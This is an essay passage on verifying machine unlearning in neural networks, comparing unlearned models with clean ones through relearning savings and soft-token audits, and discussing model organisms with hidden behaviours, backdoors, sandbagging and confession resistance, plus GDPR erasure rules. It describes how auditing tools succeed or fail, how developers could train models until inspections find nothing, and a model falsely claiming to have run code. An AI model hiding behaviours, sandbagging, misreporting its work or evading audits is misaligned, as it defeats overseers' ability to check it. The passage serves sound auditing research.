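$$P\big(\mathrm{sim}(x,D_f)\ge\delta\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The condition is that the model rarely produces anything that resembles the forget set. It doesn't restrict the weights, so a model can satisfy it and still encode everything it learned.

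A small change near the end of a network can be enough to remove knowledge from its outputs, as when image classifiers lost a class after only their last layer changed. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for language models in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They found that brief fine-tuning revived models whose outputs had collapsed. Prompting, low-precision storage and worked examples from the forget set did not, so an inspector who had tried only those three methods would have concluded that no knowledge remained.

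Sometimes the test is too weak to show whether the knowledge remains. Mandal and Gottwald made image generators stop producing male faces and then ran a membership inference attack on them. The attack's AUROC on male faces was only 0.502 for the original model, which had trained on those faces, so the scores of 0.501 to 0.509 for the four unlearned models don't show that unlearning removed anything.

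### The saving relative to a clean model

Relearning is a more demanding test. The inspector briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on part of the forgotten material, then tests it on the rest. If the model recovers the rest faster than a clean model learns it, something from the original training must have survived. Psychologists call faster relearning the savings effect, after Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century memory experiments.

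Let $N_U$ be the number of training steps the unlearned model needs to reach a chosen score on the withheld part, and $N_C$ the number a clean model needs with the same data and settings. The saving is

$$S=1-\frac{N_U}{N_C}$$

A saving of zero means the unlearned model learns as fast as the clean one, and a negative saving means it learns more slowly.

Suppose an original model answers 80% of a set of exam questions correctly, and the unlearned and clean models each answer 30%. The inspector fine-tunes both on a tenth of the forgotten textbook. After 100 steps the unlearned model answers 70%, regaining 40 of the 50 lost points. The clean model gains 35 points in the same 100 steps, reaching 65%, so most of the unlearned model's recovery was ordinary learning. The recovery alone therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge remained. If the unlearned model reached 60% after 60 steps and the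 clean model after 90, the unlearned model needed one third fewer steps, a saving of 30.

Clean models differ in this respect too, so the ranking test applies here. If five clean models took 72, 85, 90, 97 and 108 steps, the unlearned model would rank first of six, which gives a p-value of about 0.17. The inspector would need more clean models before relying on a one-third reduction in steps.

Unlearning can also change how fast a network learns in general. To check for this, the inspector can train both models on a subject that neither has seen. If the unlearned model also learns this subject a third faster than the clean model, retained knowledge does not explain why it learns the forgotten subject faster.

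The choice of questions matters as much as the number of models. Fine-tuning a clean model on a tenth of a textbook helps it answer questions about the rest, because the chapters share ideas and vocabulary, but fine-tuning it on invented birth dates doesn't help it guess others. If fine-tuning an unlearned model on half of the forgotten authors restored the exact birth dates of the other half, those dates must have still been in its weights, because a clean model could hardly have done the same.

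### Recovery measured against the original

Most relearning studies compare the relearned model with the original. Xu and colleagues, for example, had Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn abstracts of scientific papers and computer code in up to 100 successive requests, and then fine-tuned it on the forget set. After a single request, one pass over the forget set brought accuracy on it back to about 77% for several unlearning methods, close to the original 78.9%. In their main experiments, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

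These are the results for gradient ascent after 100 requests, in per cent. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set:

| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

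At the two lower rates, the model seemed ruined but then recovered almost completely. The recovery on the retain set is more informative because the fine-tuning used only forgotten texts. A model with an accuracy of 6% could hardly have learned to predict the retained texts that well from one short run on other texts, so most of its general ability must have survived the collapse.

The evidence is weaker for the forgotten texts themselves. The relearned models outscored the original on them, by up to 4.9 points with one version of NPO. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened the relevant features. A simpler explanation is that relearning was one more pass over the same texts, which would presumably have improved the original too. Either way, the score includes whatever the models learned in the last round of training.

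The paper sorts forgetting into four regimes, depending on whether it also destroys abilities the model was meant to keep and whether relearning reverses it. Forgetting counts as reversible if the relearned model does about as well on the forget set as the original. A clean model can also meet this condition. It does worse than the original at first, but if brief fine-tuning closes the gap, its ignorance counts as reversible forgetting even though it had no knowledge to recover.

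The ideal outcome for Xu and colleagues is irreversible forgetting without collateral damage. They report one apparent case, in which a method that updates only selected weights lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%. Training on unrelated text then raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set had also dropped by 14 points, and in this experiment they retrained the model only on retained or unrelated text. Training on the forgotten texts reversed milder unlearning in their other experiments, so it is the obvious next test.

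### How quickly a clean model catches up

A clean model can learn a subject surprisingly fast. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, which such models process much as language models process text. They trained some models on all the data and others on data with all viral proteins removed, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The test sequences were not in either training set.

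The filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones at predicting viral sequences within 1.4 billion tokens of further training, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. For the largest model, this took less than 80 dollars' worth of computing. The filtered models had seen no viral proteins in pretraining. But an inspector who knew only that a model had done badly on viral proteins and recovered after less than half a per cent of its original training might well conclude that the knowledge had been hidden.

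Larger models needed more computing and more tokens to catch up. They improved faster per step but had further to go, because filtering had reduced their performance more. The relearning time of a small clean model is therefore a poor baseline for a large unlearned one. The study shows how misleading recovery alone can be, but it can't measure how much less relearning an unlearned model needs than a clean one, because it has only one training run per model and no unlearned models.

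O'Brien and colleagues found much more resistance in language models, which they trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the circuit-broken models withstood. If the circuit-broken models needed over 90% fewer steps than the filtered models to relearn the subject, that is strong evidence that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in place.

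Even this resistance is limited in practice. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about 50 dollars for someone who already has the right texts.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models soon began to answer the biology questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. This is their most convincing comparison, because the articles contained little that could have taught either model the answers. If the articles had taught the circuit-broken models the answers, the filtered models would have improved too.

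That control is necessary even when the training data seem irrelevant, because fine-tuning on them can make a clean model appear to recover knowledge it never had. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the gap that had separated it from the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning.

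### Relearning more slowly than a clean model

Mandal and Gottwald ran one of the few relearning tests that compare unlearned models with a clean one. They used image-generating autoencoders, some of which had to forget the handwritten digit 1 from the MNIST collection and others male faces from the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. Their own method, UNO, trains on the retain set and adds a penalty that pushes the gradients of the retain and forget losses towards right angles. A variant, UNO-S, alternates this with gradient surgery, which removes the part of each retain-set update that lies along the forget-set gradient.

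They then trained every model on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and measured how much more often it generated the forgotten class. The table gives this increase as a multiple of the clean model's:

| Method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.32 | – |
| An earlier feature-unlearning method | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
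| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Clean model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On faces, every unlearned model regained more than the clean one, so Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the unlearned models still encoded the forgotten data. On digits, every unlearned model regained much less than the clean one, which they interpret as successful unlearning.

The second conclusion doesn't follow if the goal is to match a clean model. A network that has never seen the digit 1 learns it readily from 20 examples, and the unlearned networks did not. An inspector could use this difference to tell them apart from a clean model, so it is a trace, related to the over-forgetting that shows up in outputs. It may suit a developer who doesn't want the content to return, but it isn't evidence that the content is gone, since a network could be hard to retrain and still contain it. For gradient ascent, the zero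 probably reflects damage, because that model's images were already unrecognisable before the relearning began.

Each figure comes from one run with 128 generated images. The published ratios fit whole numbers of images, which suggests that the clean model produced about 111 more images of the digit 1 after training, compared with 29 to 35 more for the unlearned models other than gradient ascent. For male faces, the increase would be about 70 for the clean model and 93 to 107 for the others. Random variation in the generated images would typically produce a difference of about eight, so it explains neither result. But all the ratios for faces use the same clean run. If that model happened to learn slowly, all four ratios would be too high, and only more clean models could rule this out.

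Resistance to relearning is also hard to interpret without a clean model. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to the unlearning loss that pushes the model's representations of forgotten texts away from those of retained ones. They fine-tuned unlearned TOFU models on 40 forgotten examples. A model unlearned with SimNPO recovered 53% of its lost probability on the forgotten answers within 32 steps. The extra term slowed recovery for SimNPO, and slowed it much more for gradient difference. NPO models hardly recovered with or without it. Tang and Khanna treat slower recovery as an improvement, but without a clean model for comparison, it is unclear whether the extra term brought relearning closer to a clean model's speed or made it slower still, as happened with the digits.

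They also dispute that an unlearned model's representations should stay close to a clean model's, and one of their results supports them. Adding the extra term to gradient difference on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised TOFU's forget quality from about $10^{-11}$ to 0.52, so the truth ratios were no longer distinguishable from a clean model's. The term is meant to push the forgotten authors' representations away from the retained ones, which nothing in clean training would do. A model with unnatural representations can therefore still produce outputs that look clean.

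### What a saving consists of

A positive saving shows that something survived, but not necessarily the content the developer wanted to remove. Plantinga and colleagues' study of speech networks is a good example because it has unusually good controls. Each network had 109 million parameters, and the researchers had about 1,000 hours of speech in each language. Some networks switched from German to French, while the controls were either trained only on French or switched from English to French.

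All of the networks then learned German. Those with early German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than those trained only on French (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%), and in 12.8% fewer steps than those that began with English. The second comparison is more useful because the networks that began with English had also changed language once, so having learned a second language can't explain the difference. Of these relearning results, only this one allows for variation between clean models, because its confidence intervals come from several training seeds.

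Comparing internal representations was less decisive. In the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound, the networks that had started with German remained more similar to German networks than French-only networks were. But the networks that had started with English also showed some of this similarity, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The representations alone therefore could not reliably distinguish early training in German from early training in a related language, whereas relearning could.

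The advantage shrank most when the researchers exchanged the lowest layers between networks. Those layers respond to basic features of sound, before the network has identified speech sounds or words. The network had apparently kept an ability to process the sound of German rather than any German vocabulary. If the aim had been to remove what particular speakers said, this saving would be harmless. An inspector who found a 14% saving after someone unlearned a set of private recordings would need to test directly whether the network still held the private details.

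These networks lost German through ordinary training on another language, rather than through an unlearning method. The result shows that a network can keep something useful even when its outputs suggest total loss, but the size of the saving may differ after gradient ascent or RMU.

### Tests that succeed on every model

Relearning at least has an obvious control. Some other tests for hidden knowledge succeed so easily that their results mean nothing without a control. One such test uses soft tokens, which are vectors fed into a language model alongside the words of a prompt. They don't have to correspond to any word, so an auditor can adjust them freely until the model produces a particular text. Earlier work used this method to extract supposedly unlearned answers and concluded that unlearning had failed.

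Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried these attacks on models that had never seen the answers. They measured the average number of soft tokens needed to make a model give the TOFU answers. For Llama 2, the average was 2.95 after training on the invented authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning, and 3.07 for the base model, which had never been trained on those authors. None of the differences was statistically significant. The counts varied widely between questions, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but the test clearly doesn't depend on the model having learned the answer.

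They then made the models produce strings of random characters, which can't have been in the training data. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A soft token has ample room for such a string. A random string of 150 characters, drawn from the 94 they used, contains about 980 bits of information, while one soft token in a Llama model of this size consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at ordinary precision. Because the auditor must know the answer to search for the vector, the model's output may come only from what the auditor put into the vector.

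Chen and colleagues could see this at once because they had a clean model for comparison. An auditor who tested only the unlearned models would have extracted every answer and reported that all seven methods had failed.

Other tests can go wrong in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues found that disturbing the activations of their filtered models made them surprisingly good at multiple-choice biology questions, but not at completing the same facts without options to choose from. They suspect that the disturbance brought out general test-taking tricks. Filtered models could also use dangerous information that the researchers placed in the prompt, so a test that supplies background documents partly measures how well the model uses those documents. *RULER* and similar studies, which look for decodable information inside a network, need the same comparison with a clean model.

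### Whether recoverable knowledge counts as failure

Xu and colleagues hold that genuine unlearning must be irreversible, and that knowledge that returns after a little fine-tuning was only suppressed. This argument is most persuasive for models with published weights, because anyone can fine-tune them and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid the existing safeguards.

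However, clean models also fail the standard of irreversibility if it is taken literally. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models recovered with little training, and any capable model can learn a subject from a textbook. A developer can't be expected to make a model harder to teach than one that never saw the data, unless the developer's purpose is to prevent others from teaching it. The saving is a fairer criterion because it counts only the head start that the original training provides.

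The case for suppression is that it can be enough even when the knowledge remains. Mandal and Gottwald judge their methods mainly by whether the unwanted images stop appearing, which would be the first concern of a company that runs an image generator. Users who can only send prompts can't run a relearning test. O'Brien and colleagues only partly agree. They describe suppression after training as plausibly effective only when all use of a model goes through interfaces that its developer monitors, and they cite the many successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as a sign that it is fragile even there.

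For dangerous capabilities, whether suppression is enough therefore depends on who can access the weights. Suppression may be adequate for a hosted model that blocks fine-tuning and resists jailbreaks, and a negative saving would be welcome. The same model would become unsafe if its developer published the weights or somebody stole them, even though the knowledge in the weights would be unchanged.

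Deleting personal data is different because the goal is a model equivalent to a clean one. A model that still contains someone's address does not meet that goal, even if no user can extract it. Neither does a model that resists relearning more than a clean one would.

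## What the comparison with model organisms supports

Researchers who train a model organism know what property they have given it, so they can check whether an auditing tool finds it. They hope a tool that works on the organism will also work on a model that acquired the same property by accident. But the tool may succeed by detecting traces of narrow training, which the other model would lack. Inspectors of unlearned models could make a similar mistake by treating a sign of modification as a sign of knowledge. Because of this similarity, researchers may be tempted to apply findings about one kind of model to the other.

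*Three types of model organism*, an essay from 2026, sorts model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms, such as models that hide an ability until the user enters a password, are meant to be as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle. Natural organisms show how a realistic training process could go wrong. Researchers give constructed organisms the feared property directly, to study how such a model behaves. A readable trace is most harmful in a worst-case organism, because that organism is useful only if real cases are easier to catch.

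In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms, based on Llama 3.3 70B, for testing auditing tools. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and each behaviour comes in four versions. They trained two versions on 3,000 chats that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaves this way. They then trained the models not to confess, either by supervised fine-tuning on evasive answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

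An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With chat access alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, but only 22.2% on chat-trained models with KTO. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours, so the difference comes from the training. Tools that use the model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group but lowered it by nearly four percentage points in the harder one, so testing them only on the easier group would have made them look useful overall.

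### Perplexity differencing

A method from 2026, perplexity differencing, finds the trained behaviour in most organisms with very little effort. The *perplexity* of a text $x$ with $n$ tokens is high when a model $m$ gives the text a low probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_m(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from sources such as web pages and computer code. The organism continues each one for up to 100 tokens, either as plain text or as its answer to the request "Tell me anything". The auditor then ranks the completions by

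$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{reference}}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{organism}}(x)$$

and reads those at the top, which are likely under the organism and unlikely under a reference model, usually the one it started from.

The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including models with false beliefs, hidden behaviours, or backdoors, which should cause misbehaviour only after a secret trigger. The vast majority leaked the trained behaviour on unrelated text, often within the top ten completions. When a backdoor consisted of one exact sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, even without the trigger. On AuditBench, an agent that could read the top completions identified the behaviour 73% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools. The agent's success rate was close to the maximum on the document-trained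 models.

Some of this success probably comes from the organisms repeating text from their training. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, examined 18,584 completions from document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen 14B. It found that 15.2% of the completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, although no prompt told the models that they were PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% answered prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of that 41% also described the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model wrote about PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

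That answer reports flattery without flattering anyone. A model that learned to flatter through ordinary training would have no such reports to repeat, so a tool that relies on them might fail on that model.

Arcadia Alignment also found broken reasoning and weaker instruction-following in many organisms. Abhay Sheshadri replied that the reasoning problems probably came from training the Qwen versions without reasoning, and that AuditBench's main results use Llama. Another commenter thought the evidence of general damage was weak, but agreed that the trained quirks were too conspicuous for a test of auditors.

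Perplexity differencing can also find the property itself. Some model organisms have emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from harmful advice to other subjects. For these models, the top completions included harmful statements on subjects absent from the training data.

The method failed on a set of sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately do badly on tests. In one case the top completions revealed only a habit of using double negatives, which the model's makers had added as a distraction. These failures are not very surprising, since the models were continuing a few words of web text rather than taking a test. The method also failed on a model that assumes its user is a woman. None of its top 100 completions clearly showed that assumption.

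The result for a cat-loving model was ambiguous. One revealing completion ranked first in one configuration, but the model otherwise mentioned cats about as rarely as an ordinary model does. Minder and colleagues' agent recognised the cat preference in a similar organism from activation differences, without prompting it. An organism can therefore pass a test based on its text and still have a readable trace in its activations.

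On AuditBench, an unrelated reference model, OLMo 3 7B, worked nearly as well as the organism's own base model. The leaked completions must therefore be unusual for language models in general, and an auditor can find them without access to the base model.

### Swapping the two models

The developers also suggest reversing the roles to find out what a fine-tuned model has forgotten. The original model $O$ would write the completions, and the auditor would rank them by $\mathrm{PPL}_U(x)-\mathrm{PPL}_O(x)$, where $U$ is the modified model. They tried this on AuditBench's secretly pro-Russian model, and several of the top completions mentioned the United States. They have not tested it at scale, and the pro-Russian model had not undergone unlearning.

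For unlearning, the swap can work only if the original model produces text about the forgotten subject. If one random completion in 2,000 touched on virology, 10,000 completions would contain about five. Those five should rank high after gradient ascent or RMU, because both methods make such text improbable. Completions about one private person would probably never appear unless the auditor chose openings likely to produce them.

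As with a crosscoder, a clean model would be a more useful comparison than the original model. The auditor could compute the clean model's perplexity on the same completions and check whether the unlearned model's is unusually high or low. Any such method carries a privacy risk. *TRACE* (2026) describes how someone with both the original and the unlearned model can reconstruct text that the developer tried to remove.

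### How far the analogy goes

Organisms and unlearned models both come from fine-tuning on narrow data, but they differ in ways that affect what a trace means.

| Feature | Model organism | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | To add a behaviour or belief | To remove knowledge or an ability |
| Protection of other behaviour | Sometimes ordinary text or chats mixed in | Usually a retain loss |
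| Model before this training | Lacks the property | Has the content |
| Reason to hide the trace | To give auditors a realistic test | To protect privacy or pass an inspection |

A model organism tends to generate text about what it has learned. Unless unlearning has trained a model to answer "I don't know", the model has no comparable learned content to generate, so perplexity differencing in its usual direction might reveal only damage.

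In AuditBench, the model organisms trained on equal numbers of ordinary and demonstration chats were harder to audit than those trained on documents. This offers some support for the idea that a retain loss weakens the trace the way mixing in ordinary data does. However, documents and chats also differ in format, so the mixing may not be the cause.

A model organism's base model lacks both the modification and the property, so a difference between the two models could come from either. Separating these causes requires another model that had similar training but did not acquire the property. For unlearning, the missing control is a clean model.

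Detection rates from model organisms may be too optimistic if an inspector applies them to a dishonest developer. AuditBench trained its models to resist confessing, but had no reason to make them defeat every tool that other researchers might try. A developer who wants to pass an inspection could test an unlearned model against the inspector's tools and keep training until they find nothing. An honest developer might even want unlearning to leave a trace, as evidence of having acted on a deletion request.

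### From organisms to unlearned models

The argument from model organisms is that narrow training leaves a trace in a model, and unlearning is narrow training, so unlearned models must carry a trace too. Chen and colleagues' classifiers already support that conclusion directly for RMU and NPO, at least when the unlearned model is compared with the original. Model organisms add the prediction that the trace reveals the subject of the training, but this depends on narrow training always leaving a readable trace, which it doesn't.

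Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical choices, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias, they used 1,500 questions with the relevant patient feature and 500 without it, where the model had to keep the ordinary answer. They then applied the Activation Difference Lens and had a language model judge whether the resulting words were relevant to the bias. On a scale where 1 means that no word was relevant, every training recipe scored at least 0.989, even with no general text mixed in. OLMo models that had learned false cake-baking facts from documents scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

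The difference may come from what the loss covers. The baking models were trained on whole documents, whereas the medical organisms were trained only on the choice of answer. The 500 counterexamples also penalised the bias in cases where it shouldn't appear. If this explanation is right, unlearning that targets short answers and uses a closely matched retain set might also leave no readable subject.

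Narrow removal can still have wide effects, as Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, showed with two chat models. They collected each model's refusals of unsafe requests on one subject and used NPO to make those refusals less likely. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on answers that complied. These are the results for Mistral-7B when the subject was public safety. All columns except MMLU, which gives accuracy, show the percentage of test requests refused:

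| Version | Safety (target) | Cybersecurity | Religious bias | Toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 59.1 |
| NPO | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 58.0 |
| NPO with retain data | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 94.0 | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.8 | 17.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuning with retain data | 27.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 56.1 |

Refusals of cybersecurity requests almost disappeared, although the unlearning had targeted only safety requests. An inspector who checked only MMLU would have noticed little, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training before those scores fell much. Retain data from the affected subjects restored the cybersecurity refusals, but after NPO it restored only some of the refusals on religious bias. In the fine-tuned model, the retain data raised cybersecurity refusals far above their original level.

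Ordinary fine-tuning had similar side effects, so they are not specific to unlearning. The study also removed the tendency to refuse, not knowledge, and it measured misalignment only by the loss of refusals. Refusals on different subjects may rely on the same internal mechanisms. Mushtaq and colleagues found that the safety direction in Mistral's activations overlapped with all the other subjects, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety. The damage followed the same pattern, and when they targeted cybersecurity instead, refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64% but refusals on most other subjects changed little. Facts about viruses and facts about football probably share fewer mechanisms, so removing virology knowledge might have narrower effects.

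### Unlearned models as stand-ins for ignorant ones

The second inference is from unlearning to model organisms. If unlearned models differ from clean ones, an unlearned model should be a poor substitute for one trained without the relevant knowledge. Several groups would like such a substitute because training a model without that knowledge is expensive.

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) wanted to create an artificial beginner for students to teach. They made Mistral-7B unlearn questions about Python programming, because language models told to act like beginners often slip back into expert explanations. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75% at the mildest setting, and below 50% at the stronger ones. Further training on the forgotten questions, or on explanations from an artificial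 coach, restored part of the lost accuracy.

The unlearning taught the model to prefer plausible wrong answers, so the model resembles a misinformed student more than an ignorant one. That may be good enough for practice in explaining things, but it would be a problem for anyone comparing teaching methods. A lesson might seem effective only because it revived knowledge the model still had. Song and colleagues could not check this because they had no model that had never learned Python.

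The same uncertainty is more serious in *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), which proposes removing a known scientific result from a model and testing whether the model can derive it again. Under this proposal, success would count as evidence of constructive ability, and failure as evidence that the model's knowledge was never generative. But a model could succeed by recalling fragments of the proof that survived unlearning, or fail because unlearning had damaged its reasoning. A model trained without the result would avoid both problems.

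Forecasters have a similar need, because testing a trading strategy on old news is misleading if the model was trained on data about what happened next. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions and found that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reproduce real ignorance. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) instead uses two small models, one tuned on the period to forget and one on the period to keep, to make a large model behave as if its training data ended earlier. The large model's weights don't change, so it still contains the later knowledge.

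*DatedGPT* (2026) trains a new model from scratch for each cutoff year, on about 100 billion tokens. When the models scored news headlines for a trading strategy, those trained only on earlier text achieved a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 3.20. The latest model, which had trained on later text, achieved 3.65. To test whether unlearning could replace this expensive retraining, a researcher could make the latest model unlearn the later years and see whether its ratio drops to about 3.20. A higher ratio would suggest that some knowledge of the future remained, and a much lower one would suggest that unlearning had damaged the model.

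*on model organisms 1*, an essay from June 2026, compares models trained without certain data to knockout animals, which lack a particular gene. Its example is Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930. An unlearned model is more like an adult mouse given a drug to block a gene that has already influenced its development.

The second inference therefore holds for studies of how an ignorant model learns or reasons, because remaining knowledge or damage would change the result. It is weaker for studies that need only a certain level of performance. Leftover knowledge is an advantage when testing tools that recover hidden abilities, because those tools should work on unlearned models that still have it.

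### Better organisms and a clean control

One reply to the criticism of model organisms is that researchers can train them better. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trained behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chats unless there is another reason to, because it made their medical organisms' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's in all six comparisons. Mixing replaced one trace with another. With one chat collection, 11.1% of the organisms' reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the base model's.

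They prefer to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then to average the organism's weights with those of the base model:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{base}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one organism, the bias was about as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, and it fell below the researchers' threshold only at $q=0.6$ or less. Moving towards the base model also improved medical accuracy and made the reasoning look more natural. This remedy doesn't suit unlearning, because averaging an unlearned model with its original would tend to restore the forgotten content.

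Model organisms that were less damaged by training can be easier to audit. Among 19 OLMo organisms, the Logit Lens revealed the trained quirk more clearly in those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the medical organisms, the direction of this relationship depended on the bias. Damage from training can therefore make a tool look either worse or better than it is.

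Even with a more realistic organism, researchers need a clean control to tell whether a tool is responding to the property or to the training. The control is a second model made from the same base, with the same prompts, format and amount of training, but trained on ordinary behaviour instead of the behaviour under study. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five such pairs from Qwen3-8B in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Each organism misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers, for example by leaving out obvious risks. Its control was trained on the same prompts but learned to answer well every time.

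Ten prompting attacks produced the misbehaviour about equally often in organisms and controls. An auditor without a control might have taken any bad answer as a successful detection. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned 5% of the parameters in each model on open examples of the misbehaviour, and in every pair the organism learned it faster. This is much like a relearning test, with the control serving as the clean model.

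Each control had only about half as many training examples as its organism, so the match was imperfect. A further test compared seven AuditBench models with plain Qwen3-14B, so the difference could partly reflect recent fine-tuning. A result on an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-35B, offers some reassurance. This model sometimes falsely claims to have run code, a habit that other researchers had found by searching for prompts. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as fine-tuning the whole add-on, but it brought out neither of two behaviours that the search had not found.

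Similar controls would be easy to make for the other organisms. For the cake-baking model, a researcher could write 40,000 documents with correct baking tips. The Activation Difference Lens would probably produce "Culinary" for both models, which would mean it had found the topic but not the false belief. For AuditBench, the documents could report that PRISM-4 had been tested for flattery and showed none. If an agent using perplexity differencing still named flattery as the hidden behaviour, it would be reading the documents rather than detecting the behaviour.

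## Verification when no clean model is available

A matched control for a model organism takes one more round of fine-tuning, but a clean model to compare with a large unlearned model takes another full training run. According to *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026), retraining often takes weeks of computation and costs millions of dollars. A developer who retrained the model would not need approximate unlearning, so comparison with a clean model is possible mostly in research on small models. Anyone checking a commercial model has to work without it.

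### What each party can observe

| Party | Can usually observe | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Both sets of weights, training logs, any training data it kept | A clean model |
| Outside auditor | The unlearned model's answers, sometimes its token probabilities or weights | The original model, the training data, details of the unlearning method |
| Regulator | Documents and answers that the developer supplies | Independent test results |
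| Person requesting deletion | The model's answers, and their own data | Any access to the model's internals |

The regulator is the only outsider that can require a developer to produce a clean model. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary of European guidance, notes that if a developer broke data protection law during training, authorities might order it to erase part or all of the data set or retrain the model.

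### What the right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased without undue delay. The right applies on six grounds, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent or the processing was unlawful. Five exceptions cover such things as freedom of expression, legal claims and some scientific research. Organisations that violate the right risk fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

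The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce this law. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that some of these organisations had only masked or pseudonymised the data, which does not count as deletion. In its advice on back-ups, the report recommends that organisations verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. An organisation can do this for a database by searching for the record, but it cannot search a network's weights this way.

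Whether the right extends to the weights depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. Ireland's authority put this question to the EDPB (2024). France's authority, CNIL, wrote in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (January 2026) that people can exercise their rights over any model that isn't anonymous. This generally includes large language models, because they can output information about real people.

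However, CNIL doesn't require a clean model. It weighs the sensitivity of the data against the cost of retraining and accepts that this cost may be disproportionate. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that developers may retrain periodically, so that one run covers many requests, and that if they don't retrain, they must put robust filters on the system's outputs. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* adds that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify refusing a request. A filter doesn't change the weights, so a developer could follow this guidance with a model that still holds the data. CNIL's position may change. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists the treatment of non-anonymous models among the matters CNIL still plans to clarify.

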